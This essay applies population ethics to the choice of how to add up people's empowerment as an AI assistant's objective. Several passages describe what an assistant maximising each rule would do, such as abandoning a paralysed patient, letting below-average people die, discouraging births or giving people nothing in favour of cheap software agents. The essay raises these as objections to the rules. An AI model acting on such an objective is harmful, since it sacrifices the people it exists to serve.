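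### What zero bits means

Where the empowerment scale starts affects the ranking by sum only when the number of people can change. Ten people with 10 bits each have a higher total than thirty people with 3 bits each, 100 bits to 90. If the modeller then includes three light switches that each person controls, everyone gains 3 bits, the totals become 130 and 180, and the larger population ranks higher. Somebody therefore has to decide what level of empowerment counts as zero, so that adding a person at that level leaves the total unchanged.

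In population ethics, a score of zero means neutral welfare. Arrhenius defines a life with neutral welfare as one with the same welfare as a life that contains nothing good or bad for the person. An empowerment score of zero bits depends only on control, so a person who will never again be able to affect anything scores 0, as does a person who has died.

Suppose Dora is permanently paralysed and can't communicate, but enjoys music and visitors. Her care takes 2 units of resources, and Ann has 6. Giving Dora's 2 units to Ann would raise Ann's score from log₂ 7 to log₂ 9, a gain of 0.36 bits. An assistant maximising the sum would stop caring for Dora, because her death would subtract nothing from it. The assistant would keep her alive if it expected an eye tracker to give her some control later. For the same reason, it would look after a newborn baby or a patient likely to wake from a coma.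 It would abandon only people with no prospect of control, who depend on others the most.

A widower who does exactly the same thing every day has zero effective empowerment, so his death would not lower the total either.

The sum also doesn't distinguish between keeping a person and replacing them. If Ann dies and someone with as many bits of empowerment takes her place, the total is the same at every step. A newborn starts with few bits, so replacing Ann with one usually lowers the total for some years. This gives an AI maximizing the sum a reason to avoid the replacement, but only because the total is lower, not because Ann herself matters.

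Capability-based power can make things worse, because it can fall below zero in the version Heitzig and Potham published in 2025. If chance alone decides which of 1,024 equally likely ways Dora's life goes, she scores −10 bits at ζ = 2. The sum would then rise by 10 bits if she died, or if her routine were fixed so that the same thing always happened, even though an unpredictable life may be a good one.

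The 2026 version rules out negative scores, but it gives odd results if a modeller applies it to the dead. Suppose Ann's list includes the goals that her roses bloom and that her children are well. If both hold after her death, each has a capability of 1, so the formula gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A living person without any control could easily score less.

### The average

Dividing the sum by the number of people removes the incentive to create people with hardly any control. But with 100 units and either survival cost in the table, the average is highest when one person has everything.

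The average has a worse problem with people who already exist. If Ann has 2 bits of empowerment, Ben 6 and Carla 10, the average is 6. If Ann dies and drops out of the count, the average rises to 8, whereas the sum falls from 18 to 16. An assistant maximising the average would have a reason to let anyone with below-average empowerment die, provided that the others didn't lose too much empowerment as a result.

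An AI maximizing average power would also have a reason to create people in terrible situations. Arrhenius recounts an example of Parfit's in which tyrants torture nearly everybody and would torture any new children slightly less. On the average view, people there ought to have children. The same happens when capability-based power is negative, since adding people with −5 bits each to a population with −6 bits each raises the average.

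Using the average can also lead to a form of the repugnant conclusion. Zuber and colleagues point out that a similar result appears when new people join a population that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose 1,000 people have 0 bits of empowerment whatever the assistant does. Adding ten people with 10 bits each produces an average of about 0.10 bits, while adding 1,000 people with 0.3 bits each produces 0.15. The average is therefore higher after adding many people with little control than after adding a few with a lot.

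Some rules lie between the average and the total. Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying the average by a number that grows with the population but levels off. If each person adds 90% as much to that number as the person before, 100 units without a survival cost give the best result with 15 people, who have 2.9 bits each, which seems a sensible compromise. However, the rule behaves strangely when newcomers differ from those already there. Suppose one person has 100 bits. Adding one person with no control lowers the score to 95, while adding two people with 1 bit each lowers it to about 92, so the rule ranks adding one powerless person above adding two who have some control.

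Theodore Sider's alternative gives less weight to each person's score the lower they rank. With the same 90% factor, two people who have 10 bits each get a combined score of 10 + 9 = 19. If one has 11 bits and the other 8.95, the combined score rises to 19.06, even though the unweighted total is lower and the distribution is less equal. Arrhenius objects to this, and so did Sider, who never advocated the rule.

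### A critical level

Another approach subtracts a fixed number of bits from everyone's score before adding. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed this rule for well-being and called the number the critical level. Creating a person raises the total only if that person's score is above the critical level. The table applies the rule to the 100 units, without a survival cost.

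| Critical level (bits) | Best number of people | Bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the plain sum) | No limit | Falls towards 0 |
| 0.1 | 205 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 30 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.39 |

The choice of critical level therefore almost determines the answer. One bit is a natural candidate, since a person with less than that doesn't have one reliable two-way choice. But if a more detailed description of the world doubled everybody's bits, the critical level would also have to double to keep the ranking the same, whereas the ranking by plain sum would stay the same without any adjustment.

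Arrhenius shows that with a critical level, adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare, which he calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Empowerment is never negative, but a milder version of the problem still applies. With a level of 1 bit, adding one person with no control lowers the total by 1 bit, while adding eleven people with 0.9 bits each lowers it by 1.1 bits, so adding the powerless person gives the higher total. Raising the level protects future people from having too little control, but it makes this kind of result more common.

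### The bounded aggregate and smaller populations

The bounded aggregate P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) responds differently to population size than the sum does. The results below follow from that formula but do not appear in Heitzig and Potham's papers.

Everybody's term 2^(−ξI) is positive, so adding anyone with finite power makes the sum inside the logarithm larger and P smaller. If n people have I bits each, then

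P = −log₂(n × 2^(−ξI)) = ξI − log₂ n

Doubling the population therefore lowers P by 1, even if the newcomers bring their own resources and nobody loses anything. To offset this, everyone would need another 1/ξ bits, which means twice as many options when ξ = 1. With the 100 shared units and no survival cost, P is 6.7 for one person, 0.14 for ten and −5.6 for a hundred. With nobody left, the sum inside the logarithm is zero and P is infinite.

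In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart made a similar objection to the view that we should only minimise suffering, arguing that it would give a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race a duty to do so. The bounded aggregate is even harder to defend than that view, because adding a person who has a million options and never suffers lowers it.

Someone might still accept that adding people never makes the world better. The philosopher Simon Knutsson lists considerations against creating new beings, including their future suffering, the harm they may cause and their inability to consent. He also rejects the common assumption that one person's positive welfare can counterbalance another's suffering. These reasons concern suffering and harm, whereas the bounded aggregate penalises a new person simply for having less than infinite power.

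The problem comes from disempowerment focus, the axiom that adding an all-powerful person leaves the score unchanged. No other axiom for combining people's power compares populations of different sizes. Since adding someone with infinite power changes nothing, and less power must mean a lower score, adding anyone with finite power lowers the score. A designer could drop the axiom and divide the sum inside the logarithm by n. A population of equals would then score ξI whatever its size, but the score would rise, as an average does, when the least powerful people left the population.

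This matters in practice for one use of the formula that Heitzig and Potham suggest, in which a robot assists a particular person under the constraint that total human power, as measured by the formula, must not decline in the long run. The world's population doubled from 4 billion to 8 billion between 1974 and 2022. If each person's power had stayed the same and the count had included only the living, that growth would have lowered P by 1. A robot under this constraint would have had to raise everyone's power or slow the growth.

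### Keeping the dead in the count

How these rules respond to a death depends on whether the model removes the dead person from the count or keeps them in it with 0 bits. Suppose Ann has 1 bit of empowerment, Ben has 3, and Ann dies without any effect on Ben. The count then includes either Ben alone, with 3 bits, or both people, with Ann at 0 and Ben at 3.

| Rule | Both alive | Ann dies, deleted | Ann dies, kept at 0 bits |
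|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total above a critical level of 2 bits | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bounded aggregate, ξ = 1 | 0.68 | 3 | −0.17 |

The average, the critical-level total and the bounded aggregate all rise when the model deletes Ann and fall when it keeps her. Only the sum is the same either way. This is an advantage, since a programmer who forgot to keep dead people on the list would do no damage. The sum has this advantage because it gives the dead and the powerless the same score, which is also why Dora's death doesn't change it.

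The bounded rule requires the same care with time. Heitzig and Potham's long-term score adds a negative term for every moment, so a shorter history has fewer of them. Take one person with 3 bits at every step, with γ = 0.9 and the other parameters at 1. If the person lives indefinitely, the long-term score is −0.32. If the person dies after one step and the model stops, the score is 3. If the model continues and gives the dead person 0 bits at each later step, the score is −3.19. Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem in their example of a robot with a destroy button, where the world goes on after the robot is gone.

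Keeping the dead on the list removes the incentive to let people die, but newcomers still lower the bounded aggregate. One could also list everyone who might ever be born, again at 0 bits. With ξ = 1, bringing a person into existence then changes their term from −1 to −1/k, where k is their number of options, so it raises the aggregate whenever they have more than one option. The repugnant conclusion then returns, because the rule gives strong priority to people with few options, and this becomes a reason to create more of them. With 100 units and no survival cost, the gain from creating n people is 100n/(n + 100), which keeps rising with n. With the survival cost, the gain peaks at 50 people with 1 bit each, compared with 37 people with 1.43 bits each under the sum.

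### What the impossibility theorems add

So far every rule has had at least one bad result. Arrhenius has proved several theorems that make this look unavoidable, at least for well-being. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, shows that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions at once. In rough terms, they are:

- If everyone in one population is equally well off, and better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the first population is better.
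- A tiny gain for one person can't outweigh very large gains for enough others.
- A slight loss for one of the best-off people can be worth it if it raises enough worse-off people to nearly the same level.
- Adding some number of people with bad lives is never better than adding any number of people with good ones.
- Adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some people with terrible lives together with any number whose lives are barely good.

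Total utilitarianism fails the last condition because it implies what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a population of terrible lives and barely good ones can be better than a population of excellent lives. The sum fails the same condition if scores can be negative. For example, a million people with 10 bits each have a total of 10 million bits. A million people with −10 bits each, together with more than 200 million people with 0.1 bits each, have a higher total. The bounded aggregate fails the condition about adding bad lives, because adding 1,025 people with 1,024 options each lowers it more than adding one person with no choice does.

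Ordinary empowerment is never negative, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But it avoids the theorem only by leaving out the lives that make the theorem difficult, because people in agony can have many options and empowerment doesn't measure their agony. The argument with ten people and then twenty uses only positive scores, so it applies to empowerment in bits without modification.

Better measurement won't avoid the result, because Arrhenius notes that it holds even if we can compare welfare fully between people on a scale with a true zero, which is roughly what measuring empowerment in bits is meant to provide. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem in the theorem Arrhenius favours. Critics have pointed out that the theorems assume a finite number of slight steps can lead from any level of welfare to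 any other. This is clearly true for bits, because a hundred steps of a tenth of a bit lead from 10 bits to zero. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* argues for a version about uncertain prospects that doesn't need the assumption.

*The Problem of Optimal Population Size* lists three responses to the theorems: give up one of the conditions, become a moral sceptic, or explain the theorems away. A philosopher can leave the matter open, but a programmer whose assistant can affect births and deaths has to choose a rule. The repugnant conclusion alone is therefore a weak reason to reject the sum, since the alternatives have comparable faults. Dora's case is a stronger objection because it concerns a person who already exists and doesn't depend on any view about how many people there should be.

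### Fixing the list of people

Heitzig and Potham define their score for a given set of people and never let the robot change who is in it. A designer could make this a rule by having the assistant serve everyone alive on the day it starts and keep counting them after they die. Creating people would then add nothing to the score, and no death could raise it by reducing the number of people counted. This is probably good enough for an assistant that helps a family with the housework.

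Summing over a fixed list of people works badly over longer periods. Suppose Ann and Ben share 10 units equally, and a person with m units has log₂(1 + m) bits of empowerment, so they have 2.58 bits each. If they have a child and divide the units equally among the three of them, each has 2.12 bits. The sum for the whole family rises from 5.17 to 6.35 bits, but the sum for Ann and Ben alone falls to 4.23. An assistant whose list included only Ann and Ben would therefore have a reason to discourage the birth, and if the child were born, it would give all the units to the parents. A century later, everyone on the list would have died and the assistant would have no one to serve.

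Updating the list whenever a child is born solves only part of this. The assistant would give the child a share of the units after the birth, but beforehand it would still count the birth as a loss of 0.94 bits. The designer could tell the assistant to treat future births as given and ignore its own influence on them. This instruction would be hard to follow for an assistant that plans housing or runs a fertility clinic, because most of what it does affects who is born.

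A fixed list of people also leaves the earlier problem of comparing them unsolved. Arrhenius observes that if we can't compare people's welfare at all, impossibility results like those Kenneth Arrow proved arise even when the population never changes. The sum avoids these results only if one bit of empowerment is the same amount of control for everyone.

### Who is counted

Someone also has to decide which people the sum includes. Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that in very large settings, questions of population ethics and of who counts as human "might arise", as with any other approach to alignment. In 2026, they wrote that such questions were "likely to arise", much as they do in welfare theory. They don't propose an answer in either paper.

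The choice of whom to count can outweigh everything else in the objective. Suppose a farm has 10,000 hens, each of which can choose among four perches, and the farmer's family of four have 3 bits each. If hens count, they have 20,000 bits in total and the family has 12. Adding a fifth perch for every hen would raise the sum by about 3,200 bits, so an assistant maximising it would focus almost entirely on perches. An assistant maximising the bounded aggregate would also favour the hens, because they have fewer options than the family. Arrhenius notes that if a theory of welfare includes animals, the huge population in the repugnant conclusion could consist of sheep.

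Software agents would be a harder case still, because creating them could take very few resources. Suppose they counted equally, had the same return curve as people, and needed only a thousandth of a unit each to keep running. With 100 units to share, the total would peak at 138 bits, with about 2,170 agents at 0.06 bits each. The best total for people is 53 bits, and no mixture of people and agents does better than agents alone, so an assistant that maximised the sum would give the people nothing.
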